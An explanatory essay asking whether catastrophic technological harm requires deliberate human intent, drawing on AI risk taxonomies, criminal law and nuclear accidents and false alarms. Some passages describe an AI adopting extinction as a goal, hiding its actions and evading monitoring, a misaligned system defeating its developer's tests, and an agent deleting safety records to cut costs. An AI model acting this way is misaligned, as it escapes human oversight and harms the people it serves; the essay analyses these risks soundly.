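# Whether serious technological harm requires deliberate human intent

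## The claim and the meanings of intent

Technologies have harmed people on a large scale through weapons, industrial disasters, pollution and faulty machines. People who study risk disagree about how much of the worst harm requires a deliberate plan. Some hold that a catastrophe always requires someone who plans it and wants it to happen. Others hold that ordinary people pursuing ordinary aims can cause one. If the first view is right, governments can concentrate on keeping dangerous tools and materials away from malicious people, but if the second is right, they also need to watch careful and well-meaning organisations. Lawyers and safety engineers have argued over versions of this question for generations, and the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it.

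### The claim at its strongest

Killing or ruining very many people is hard. It takes many steps in the right order, most of them expensive and some requiring rare skill, and other people will try to stop the work once they notice it. Those steps do not all happen by chance. Somebody has to plan them, pay for them and know how to carry them out, and nobody goes to such trouble without wanting the result. A technology is only a means, and without a malicious user it may break or injure some people, but it does not threaten catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, since they have only ever been built deliberately.

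The investor Marc Andreessen applies this line of thought to AI in a 2023 essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z, describing AI as a computer program that people own and control "like any other technology". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is mathematics and code and did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, similarly argued in an article by The Decoder that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that AI systems will take their goals and motivations from people. On this view, the aims behind any harm are human.

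Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, makes a more careful argument for part of the claim. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to figure out how an AI system could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A designed combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but killing the rest would require reaching communities that had isolated themselves. An AI system could make the Earth uninhabitable with industrial greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide if it arranged the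 production of a few hundred megatons and evaded international monitoring.

Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". The AI system would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the society that maintained it had collapsed. These requirements are close to those in the general claim: an aim, a plan, resources and know-how.

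Vermeer's argument supports less than the general claim, though. His team considered only extinction and deliberately left out global catastrophe and the collapse of society. A nuclear war that killed billions would not count, so the finding leaves open whether harm on that scale can happen without anyone wanting it. The planner in his scenarios is also a machine, and he grants that somebody might create an AI system with all four capabilities "perhaps even unintentionally". In that case, an AI would plan the extinction, possibly without any human wanting it. His work therefore gives some support to the idea that the very greatest harm needs planning, but none to the idea that the planner must be a malicious person.

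### Building, using and harming

People discussing "intent" tend to conflate three claims: that someone must intend to build the dangerous technology, that someone must intend to use it, and that someone must intend the harm.

Suppose a woman driving to work hits and kills a pedestrian. The manufacturer meant to build the car and she meant to drive it, but neither meant anyone to die. Now suppose instead that she had parked the car on a hill, the handbrake failed, and the car rolled down and killed the same man while nobody was using it. In both cases, thousands of skilled people built the car deliberately and at great expense, but we can't infer from this whether the death was deliberate. An argument that goes from the effort of making a technology to the motives of whoever does harm with it skips two steps, because it doesn't show that anyone used the technology deliberately or that they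 meant to cause harm.

The claim about building also depends on what the builder intended. A company that sells a car with a defective brake intended to build the car, but it did not intend to build a dangerous one and may not have known that it had.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses a real death of this kind. In early 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

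People built, owned and used that car, as Andreessen says people do with every technology. They intended the test drive, and they intended to disable the brake, but on this account nobody wanted the pedestrian dead. People can own a technology and make the decisions at every stage without any of them seeking the harm that results. So even if Andreessen's description of AI is entirely right, it does not show that harm requires malice.

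### Degrees of fault

Criminal law draws finer distinctions than "on purpose" and "by accident". The best-known set in the United States comes from the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, completed it in 1962. The code ranks four mental states from the most to the least blameworthy.

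| Mental state | What is in the person's mind | A driver who kills a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the result | She steers at a man because she wants him dead |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | She flees the police through a packed market |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | She races a friend through the town centre |
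| Negligence | She is unaware of a serious, unjustified risk that a reasonable person would have seen | She drives for weeks without noticing that her brakes are failing |

For this claim, intent to harm means wanting the harm, either as a goal or as a means to one. A driver who runs down a witness to stop him testifying intends harm, even if she bears him no grudge. The driver in the market does not, since she would be glad if everyone jumped clear. The Code still treats a knowing killing as murder, just like a purposeful one, and a defender of the claim could fairly say that such a death results from a human decision, made by someone who foresaw it. It is better to record cases like hers as knowledge rather than intent and let readers judge how far they support the claim.

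A reckless person sees a risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person fails to see a risk they should have seen. For both, the Code requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary lapse is not a crime. Under the Code, a reckless killing is normally manslaughter, and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. People involved in the same death can have different degrees of culpability. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe have the Uber case right, the engineers knew they were trading safety for appearances, which puts them nearer to recklessness than to negligence, while the chief executive may have known nothing about the brake.

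Strict liability sits below the ladder because it requires no guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code allows it only for minor offences that carry no prison sentence, but American civil law applies it more widely. A company that blasts rock with explosives generally pays for the damage, however careful it was, and a manufacturer pays for injuries from a car that left the factory with a defective brake, even if its inspections were excellent. Courts and legislatures would have little use for such a rule if harm were always caused by someone who intended it or was careless.

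Harm at the lower levels of blame is commonly called an "accident", meaning a harmful event that nobody wanted. The word leaves open whether somebody is to blame, although some safety specialists dislike it because it seems to excuse everyone. A defender of the claim can accept this and still object that such accidents kill only one pedestrian at a time. Homicide law can't settle that objection, because it sorts deaths by blame and was never meant to measure how large an unwanted harm can grow.

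### How researchers sort AI risks by intent

People already usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents in 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out to improve on that division. In the clearest cases of misuse, a person uses a technology to do harm deliberately, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. They define accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They objected that both categories identify only the last link in a chain of causes, the bad user or the faulty system.

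Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which comes from incentives, competition or the surrounding system. They call a risk structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave it roughly the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in AI that helps a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. Fearing the loss of its ability to strike back, the rival might attack first in a crisis, even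 though it had wanted only to defend itself.

Structural risk overlaps only in part with harm without intent, though the two are easy to confuse. The Uber engineers and the generals of 1914 both worked under structural pressure, but the engineers wanted no one hurt, while the generals meant to kill enemy soldiers. Still, no one in 1914 may have wanted a war of that size. A defender of the claim can therefore point to plenty of intent to harm in the railway example, and a critic can reply that the intended harm was much smaller than what followed.

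Google DeepMind's researchers divided the risks differently, into four categories, in a 2025 report on the safety of advanced AI. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the report, gives the main driver of each. In misuse, the user is an adversary who instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and does something that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without realising it. In the summary's example, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps) runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

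DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by applying the ladder's idea of knowledge to a machine. It does so because testing, backup systems and other standard engineering should deal with mistakes about as well as they deal with human error, whereas a system that knowingly works against its developer may defeat a test. Other writers use "misalignment" more broadly, for any case in which an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, regardless of what the system knows.

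A third approach is to count risks by cause and intent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from other people's classifications. In the latest published version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which 1,480 had enough detail for the researchers to code the causes. They coded the entity that causes the harm separately from the intent. They attributed 42 per cent of the risks to a decision or action of an AI system, 38 per cent to humans, and 21 per cent to an interaction of the two or to no clear source. They classed 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. Intent was unspecified for the remaining 30 per cent or so.

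The figures describe which risks the frameworks list. They don't measure how likely or severe each risk is, and they don't count recorded incidents, so they don't show that a third of AI harm is malicious. Slattery and colleagues also define "intentional" broadly, as any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, a firm that automates its offices and expects to lay off staff causes intentional harm, even if every manager regrets it. The category therefore includes harm done knowingly as well as harm done on purpose. Because entity and intent are separate columns, some of the intentional harm may also be caused by an AI system.

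The classifications differ in how they treat an AI system's own aims. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut costs, and the agent deletes safety records because that saves money. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe this is an accident, since nobody intended the system to behave that way. In DeepMind's scheme it is misalignment if the agent knew that its developer did not intend the deletion, and a mistake if it did not know. Slattery and colleagues could code it as a harm that an AI system caused intentionally. Andreessen would presumably object to all talk of a program's intentions. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what such systems are, but the claim about human intent does not depend on resolving it, because no person in the example wanted the records deleted, whether or not the agent "wanted" anything.

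### Testing the claim

For any case of technological harm, we can ask who, if anyone, intended to build the technology, to use it, or to cause the harm. We can also ask who or what supplied the planning, resources and knowledge. Machines may have supplied some of these, and part of the work may have needed no planner because physics or biology did it.

The claim holds if someone wanted each great harm and brought those ingredients together to cause it, but it is weakened if the ingredients were already in place for some other reason. Uber, for example, had ample money, plans and expert engineers, which it had assembled to produce a car that would drive itself safely.

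## What building a nuclear weapon demands

The physics of nuclear weapons makes them the best example for the view that catastrophe needs a planner. A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Very few materials can sustain this reaction, and bombs mostly rely on two of them, plutonium and a form of uranium called uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of the uranium in the ground. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction and is so similar chemically that ordinary refining doesn't separate the two. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A would-be bomb maker therefore has to build plants that separate the two kinds of uranium, or reactors that turn uranium into plutonium.

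A nuclear bomb has to bring its fissile material together faster than the material blows itself apart. Physicists call the material critical when enough of it sits close together to sustain a chain reaction. The reaction then heats the material, which expands, so more neutrons escape without hitting anything and the reaction dies down. If the material comes together slowly, it pushes itself apart, boils or melts long before it has released much energy. A fire, an earthquake or a worker's mistake at a uranium store won't bring the material together fast enough.

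### The Manhattan Project

The United States was the first country to meet both demands, through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme that had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, $1.19 billion of that went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, whose plants enriched uranium, and $390 million went to Hanford in Washington State, whose reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million. The government spent about $21 on the two sites that made the material for every dollar it spent on the Los Alamos laboratory.

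More than 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, cited in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* Many stayed only briefly, and Statista puts the workforce in June 1944 at almost 130,000, most of them in construction. Oak Ridge grew into a city of 75,000 that did not appear on maps. It used about 1 per cent of US electricity, based on figures in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

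All this supports the claim. The project needed planning, money and knowledge on a scale that only a determined government could supply, and these could not plausibly have come together by luck. The harm was also deliberate, since the leaders who ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 intended to destroy both cities to make Japan surrender.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know what they were making, because its managers told each person only what the job required. An electrician at Oak Ridge could help build an atomic bomb without knowing about the bomb. A small group at the top intended to build the weapon, and everyone else worked for wages. This slightly complicates even the best case for the claim that serious harm requires deliberate intent, because most of the effort came from people who didn't share the aim.

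### Chain reactions that nobody arranged

A nuclear chain reaction can start without human involvement. Evidence found in 1972 at the Oklo uranium mine in Gabon indicated that one had started there about two billion years earlier. The chemist Paul Kuroda had already worked out what a natural reactor would need: enough uranium in the rock, enough uranium-235 in that uranium, very little of the elements that absorb neutrons, and a moderator, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split the next nucleus. *The Workings of an Ancient Nuclear Reactor*, in Scientific American, describes how 16 separate zones in Oklo and a neighbouring mine came very close to those conditions.

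In the natural reactor, groundwater was the moderator. Uranium was also richer in uranium-235 then. WashU's *Researchers describe how natural reactor worked* puts the share at about 3 per cent, roughly the level in modern reactor fuel, compared with 0.72 per cent now. Because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, its share is now too low for even the richest deposit to become a reactor.

Water kept the reaction going by slowing the neutrons enough to split many nuclei. As the rock heated up, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped until more seeped in. Alex Meshik and his colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis worked out that the reactor repeatedly ran for 30 minutes, then shut down for two and a half hours. "It's amazing it didn't explode," Meshik told Live Science in *Natural Nuclear Reaction Powered Ancient Geyser*.

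The American Physical Society's *Natural Reactors* reports that the reactor at Oklo ran at about 100 kilowatts, enough for around 1,000 light bulbs, for 150,000 years and used up more than five tons of uranium-235. That adds up to roughly the energy of 100 million tons of TNT, more than any bomb has ever released. Geology supplied the fuel and released this energy without human help, but much more slowly than a bomb does.

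People have also started chain reactions by mistake. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian study published by Los Alamos, describes 60 such accidents, excluding those at large power reactors. Twenty-two happened in plants that processed nuclear material, where the safety rules were meant to keep anything from going critical. The other 38 happened during experiments or at research reactors, where the staff often meant to come close to criticality and overshot.

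The 22 plant accidents killed nine people, and three survivors had limbs amputated. None of the accidents damaged equipment. All but one involved liquids, which tend to stop their own reactions much as the water did at Oklo.

In January 1963, a supervisor at the Siberian Chemical Combine copied down a laboratory result wrongly, so the workers believed that a batch held a tenth of the uranium it really did. One of them later phoned the laboratory for a fresh measurement, which should have exposed the mistake. But the laboratory gave him the figure for a different vessel, which happened to hold a solution ten times weaker. The next tank they filled went critical nine times in about ten hours. Each time, heat and gas bubbles made the liquid expand and pushed some of it up into the pipes, which stopped the chain reaction. When the liquid cooled and drained back, the reaction started again. Nobody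 died, and the plant was running again within 12 hours.

Expertise didn't always prevent accidents. In 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear centre, received fatal doses of radiation when they repeated an experiment with one change and underestimated its effect. Both men had theatre tickets for that evening, and investigators blamed the accident on overconfidence and haste.

### Tokaimura

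The most recent accident in the review, which also disturbed the most people, happened on 30 September 1999 at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Three workers were preparing uranium for an experimental reactor. The licence held by the plant's operator, JCO, limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and required the workers to put the solution into columns whose shape let enough neutrons escape to keep it from going critical. Instead, they mixed the solution in steel buckets, which saved about an hour, and poured it through a funnel into a wide tank. The tank was easier to empty because the tap under the columns was only 10 centimetres off the floor.

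Workers were pouring the seventh batch into the tank when it went critical. It held about 16 kilograms of uranium by then, according to the *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had sent three experts to Japan. There was no explosion. Cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into it and helped keep the reaction going for about 20 hours, until teams of workers drained the water, each going in for two or three minutes. The authorities evacuated 161 people from their homes and workplaces and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors.

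McLaughlin and colleagues put the total at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ split nuclei, which released about as much energy as burning two and a half litres of petrol. The Hiroshima bomb released several hundred thousand times as much in an instant. The radiation was still lethal at arm's length. The man holding the funnel died after 82 days and the man pouring after 210. The third worker, who was at a desk a few metres away, left hospital after almost three months.

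It is hard to say how much blame the managers deserve. Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* reports that a production manager and a managing director had approved the buckets, and that JCO hid the change from the regulators because it knew they would refuse. The workers then went further than even the altered procedure allowed. Hiding the change suggests recklessness, though a manager can know that a regulator would refuse without believing that anyone might die. McLaughlin and colleagues found that people at every level of JCO had a poor grasp of what makes uranium go critical, and the licence stated that such an accident was not credible. If the managers believed that, they were negligent rather than reckless, but in either case nobody wanted the workers hurt.

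Tokaimura gives some support to the claim that serious technological harm requires deliberate intent. The workers' mistake with the tank was about as bad as it could have been, yet it killed two people and frightened a town, while a bomb would have killed tens of thousands. This support is limited to accidents with loose material, because the makers of a finished weapon have already worked out how to bring the material together fast enough for a nuclear explosion.

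No country has reported another of these accidents since Tokaimura, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), which attributes the decline to stricter standards, better equipment and plants sharing what they had learned. These measures worked because the people causing the accidents didn't want them to happen, and would not have stopped someone who wanted to do harm.

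### Castle Bravo

The unplanned reactions described so far were all feeble, but a large nuclear explosion can also release far more energy than its designers planned. On 1 March 1954, the United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons, so more than half of the energy was unplanned. It remains the largest nuclear test the United States has carried out.

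The mistake was about lithium. A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms, and Bravo used a new solid fuel containing two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, about 40 per cent of the lithium, to feed the fusion, and assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do almost nothing. In the explosion, neutrons broke the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* compares the effect to throwing petrol on a small fire.

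Fallout from the test spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. About 80 people on Rongelap, some 110 miles away, and on nearby Ailinginae received the heaviest civilian doses. Nobody had told them to leave, according to an article in the National Security Archive's collection, because the planners thought the fallout would miss the inhabited atolls or reach them only after most of its radioactivity had faded.

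The planners meant to build the bomb and set it off. They also knew it would produce fallout and had thought about where the fallout would go, so it's fair to ask whether they were reckless to leave people on those islands. But on this account they expected the islanders to be safe, which is very different from wanting them irradiated. Nobody would have been hurt without a deliberate test, but that shows only that someone had to intend the explosion.

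Bravo also challenges the idea that a catastrophe requires know-how. The designers had plenty of it and needed it to build the bomb, but the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had predicted because of something they didn't know.

### Setting fire to the air

During the war, some of the same physicists had worried about a far worse surprise, that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere around the whole planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller did calculations suggesting the bomb's heat might start runaway fusion in the air. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

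Teller gave the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski. For the burning to spread, each patch of air would have to gain more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation, and Konopinski found that it would lose more than it gained. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible". According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world before the first atomic test in July 1945, but physicists already knew by then that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite.

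Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the work in 1946, in a report slightly more cautious than Bethe's recollection. They concluded that a self-spreading reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but that the margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach. They also asked for further study, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental evidence behind it.

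Atmospheric ignition is poor evidence that unintended catastrophes happen, because it was never possible. But the physicists' good intentions didn't make it impossible. If nitrogen burned more easily, people who wanted only to win a war would have killed everyone, and a search for malicious people would have found none. Only calculation could rule this out. The physicists calculated correctly, but nine years later the designers of the Bravo test miscalculated its yield.

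### What the effort proves

The Manhattan Project shows that some dangerous capabilities exist only when people work towards them deliberately, at vast expense. This is a good reason to think that nobody will build a nuclear weapon by accident, and that a small group of criminals would struggle to build one at all. In the 1940s people had to do all of the planning, and whether AI systems could one day take over some of it is a separate question.

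The difficulty of building a bomb is a much weaker reason to think that nuclear harm will always be deliberate. A finished bomb already contains the purified material and the means of bringing it together, so setting it off doesn't take another half a million people or $2 billion. It may take only an order, a false alarm or a faulty switch, depending on how the bomb is made and guarded.

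## How nuclear weapons can explode or be launched by mistake

A finished nuclear weapon could explode accidentally in a crash, a fire or an electrical fault, or leaders could order a launch because they wrongly believe that an enemy has already attacked. As far as the public record shows, neither has happened. Several accidents and false alarms have come close, though engineers and historians still disagree about how close.

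### Always and never

A country with nuclear weapons wants them to explode whenever its leaders order it and never otherwise. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) takes this formulation from the journalist Eric Schlosser and points out that the two demands can conflict. Every extra lock or switch that keeps a bomb from going off in a fire could also fail and keep it from exploding when a crew means to use it.

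Crews kept the fissile material for early American nuclear bombs in a separate capsule until they might need it, so a crash could set off a bomb's ordinary explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began deploying "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the fissile material permanently inside. These were ready for immediate use, but their safety depended on switches and on the design of the explosives. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". But a 1959 study from Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, described safety as "a matter of playing percentages", because the military needed weapons it could use quickly and absolute safety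 would rule those out. The study also warned that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

Most nuclear bombs squeeze their fissile material with a surrounding layer of high explosive, which must go off at many points almost simultaneously. A bullet or a fire is likely to set it off at a single point, which should blow the material apart instead of squeezing it. One of the numerical limits that American designers now work to, called one-point safety, requires that such a detonation have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. According to Wellerstein, some earlier American designs ran a real risk of a nuclear explosion in these circumstances.

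In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the probability of premature detonation from any cause. In normal storage and handling, a weapon may have at most a one in a billion chance of a nuclear explosion over its lifetime. In each accident, such as a crash or fire, the limit is one in a million. If ten thousand weapons each just met the lifetime limit over ten years of service, their combined risk would be about one in a million a year, which matches the National Security Archive's description of the standard.

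Testing these figures directly would require crashing about a million bombers, so engineers have to rely on analysis of the design. In newer American weapons, a barrier isolates the firing circuits and opens only in response to a signal that a stray current is very unlikely to reproduce. Another part is supposed to fail in a fire before the barrier does, leaving the bomb inoperable. Older weapons lacked these features, and when Sandia's experts reviewed the arsenal in the mid-1970s, they couldn't work out how likely some weapons were to detonate in certain accidents. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement were enough, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sandia's experts found that attitude disturbing and identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention.

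### Goldsboro

The best-documented close call happened on 24 January 1961. A B-52 bomber on a routine armed patrol began leaking fuel from its right wing and turned back towards its base at Goldsboro, North Carolina. The pilots lost control on the approach, and the commander ordered all eight men out. Five survived. The aircraft broke up and released two hydrogen bombs, each of about 3.8 megatons, or about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

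To use such a bomb, the crew would have pulled out its safety pins with a cord from the cockpit and turned a control to move a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". The crew did neither, but one bomb went through most of the firing sequence.

1. The twisting of the bomb bay pulled out the safety pins.
2. As the bomb fell, rods slid out of it and triggered a small generator, which activated a low-voltage battery and started a timer.
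3. The parachute opened.
4. A pressure switch closed as the bomb lost height and passed current to the arm/safe switch, which was still on "safe" and passed it no further.
5. After 42 seconds the timer activated a high-voltage battery.
6. The bomb hit the ground, and the impact closed the switch in its nose that should have fired it. Because the arm/safe switch had blocked the current, the firing unit had no charge.

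The other bomb fell without its parachute and sank into a muddy field after its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds. When a disposal team dug out its arm/safe switch, the indicator was on "arm". Sandia's analysts concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the contacts, so the bomb could not have fired. The National Security Archive named this bomb as the one closest to detonation, then corrected itself when Schlosser pointed out that the bomb with the parachute had come closer.

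Experts have disagreed about how to interpret the arm/safe switch's role in the accident. Sandia's analysts wrote in 1961 that the switch had worked as designed. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reassessed the accident and wrote that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. By Jones's count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2013). In an internal Sandia film, one engineer says that both descriptions are possible, and another recalls about thirty incidents in which such switches moved to "arm" without anyone intending it.

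Thirty failures among many switches over many years don't make it likely that this one would have failed that night. Jones worried more that an aircraft breaking up in mid-air could short-circuit current into the wire that armed the switch. The crash that defeated the other barriers might then have defeated the last one too. A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs with an improved switch. Military analysts concluded that a short circuit had probably let a pulse of current bypass the switch and activate the low-voltage batteries in one bomb. That bomb was still far from exploding, but the accident makes it harder to assume that the Goldsboro switch would have held in any crash.

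Wellerstein estimates that if the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, fallout could have reached fatal levels over nearly a thousand square miles. Nobody would have decided to detonate it, because the crash set off almost all the steps that the crew would have had to carry out.

Later accidents came less close to a nuclear explosion. In 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, killing seven men. The ordinary explosives in at least two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, which is the outcome one-point safety is meant to ensure. Much the same happened in 1968, when a B-52 with four bombs crashed on sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The Pentagon then stopped flying nuclear-armed patrols. In 1980 a technician at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that punctured a missile's fuel tank. The missile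 exploded hours later, killing one man and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

### False alarms

Even if every weapon works properly, a leader could order a launch in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way. The United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch before an incoming attack can destroy them, so their leaders may have to decide whether to launch based only on satellite and radar data.

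*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how the American warning system filters alarms. When one kind of sensor picks up a possible attack, officers hold a "missile display conference" to investigate. If a second kind of sensor agrees, they hold a "threat assessment conference". They call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president only if they have high confidence in the warning. The yearly counts for 1977 to 1983 add up to 999 missile display conferences, six threat assessment conferences and, apparently, no missile attack conferences.

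Two of the best-known false alarms happened in 1979 and 1980. In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because a technician had run a training exercise on the live system. A Common Dreams opinion piece (2016) says the Strategic Air Command scrambled its bombers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip inserted false missile counts into NORAD's messages to other command posts. The Pentagon reportedly phoned President Carter's national security adviser, waking him to report a huge launch, although some accounts place that call in 1979. The missile counts changed without any pattern, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

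On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, which would have arrived in perhaps 20 minutes. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a false alarm.

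In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be an American submarine-launched missile, which could have reached its target in roughly ten minutes. Officers alerted President Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended when the radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

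Checking other sensors quickly exposed the computer faults of 1979 and 1980. It would have helped less in 1995, when the radar was tracking a real rocket and people misidentified it. There may also be no time to check. A missile from the other side of the world leaves leaders up to half an hour to decide, but Barrett and colleagues calculate that one from a submarine close to the coast could leave them effectively none. They also assume that in a crisis both countries would act on one kind of sensor instead of waiting for two, so a false alarm that would be harmless in calm times might be very dangerous during a confrontation.

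### Whether such a war would be an accident

Barrett and colleagues call an attack "inadvertent" if a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They reserve "accidental" for a weapon that launches or explodes without any direction from leaders. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, instead use "inadvertent" for a deliberate act by a state that doesn't realise it is crossing its rival's red line.

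Leaders who launched nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm would intend to harm people as a means of defending their country. They would want the missiles to destroy their targets, and they would know that enormous numbers of people would die. But they would be responding to an attack that did not exist, and they would never have given the order if they had known. They would be like a man who shoots someone he takes for a burglar in the dark and then finds that he has killed his son. He meant to shoot the person in front of him, yet under the Model Penal Code, if he honestly but carelessly believed that he had to defend himself, his crime is manslaughter or negligent homicide, not murder.

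The strike would therefore be intentional, even though the war would have started by accident. A defender of the claim that great harm requires intent can fairly count this as a supporting case, since people planned, paid for and ordered the attack. But keeping weapons away from malicious people would not prevent a war between two governments that each wanted only to defend itself.

### Putting numbers on the risk

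A simple formula shows how a small risk builds up. Suppose that serious false alarms arrive at random, on average r times a year, and that each has a chance p of leading to a launch. Over T years we would expect rpT mistaken launches on average, and the probability of at least one is

1 − exp(−rpT)

If there is one serious alarm every four years (r = 0.25) and each has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a launch (p = 0.01), then over 40 years (T = 40) rpT is 0.1 and the risk of a launch is about 9.5 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p. The risk would be about 1 per cent if p were 0.1 per cent, and 39 per cent if p were 5 per cent. The formula also uses the same r and p for every year, although a crisis would probably raise both the number of alarms and the chance that leaders believed them.

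Barrett and colleagues try to allow for this. They map the combinations of events that could lead from an alarm to a launch, give each step a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and run the model 10,000 times with different values from those ranges. The table, from the preprint of their article, shows the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by either country.

| Estimate of yearly risk | If leaders might believe an alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
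|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

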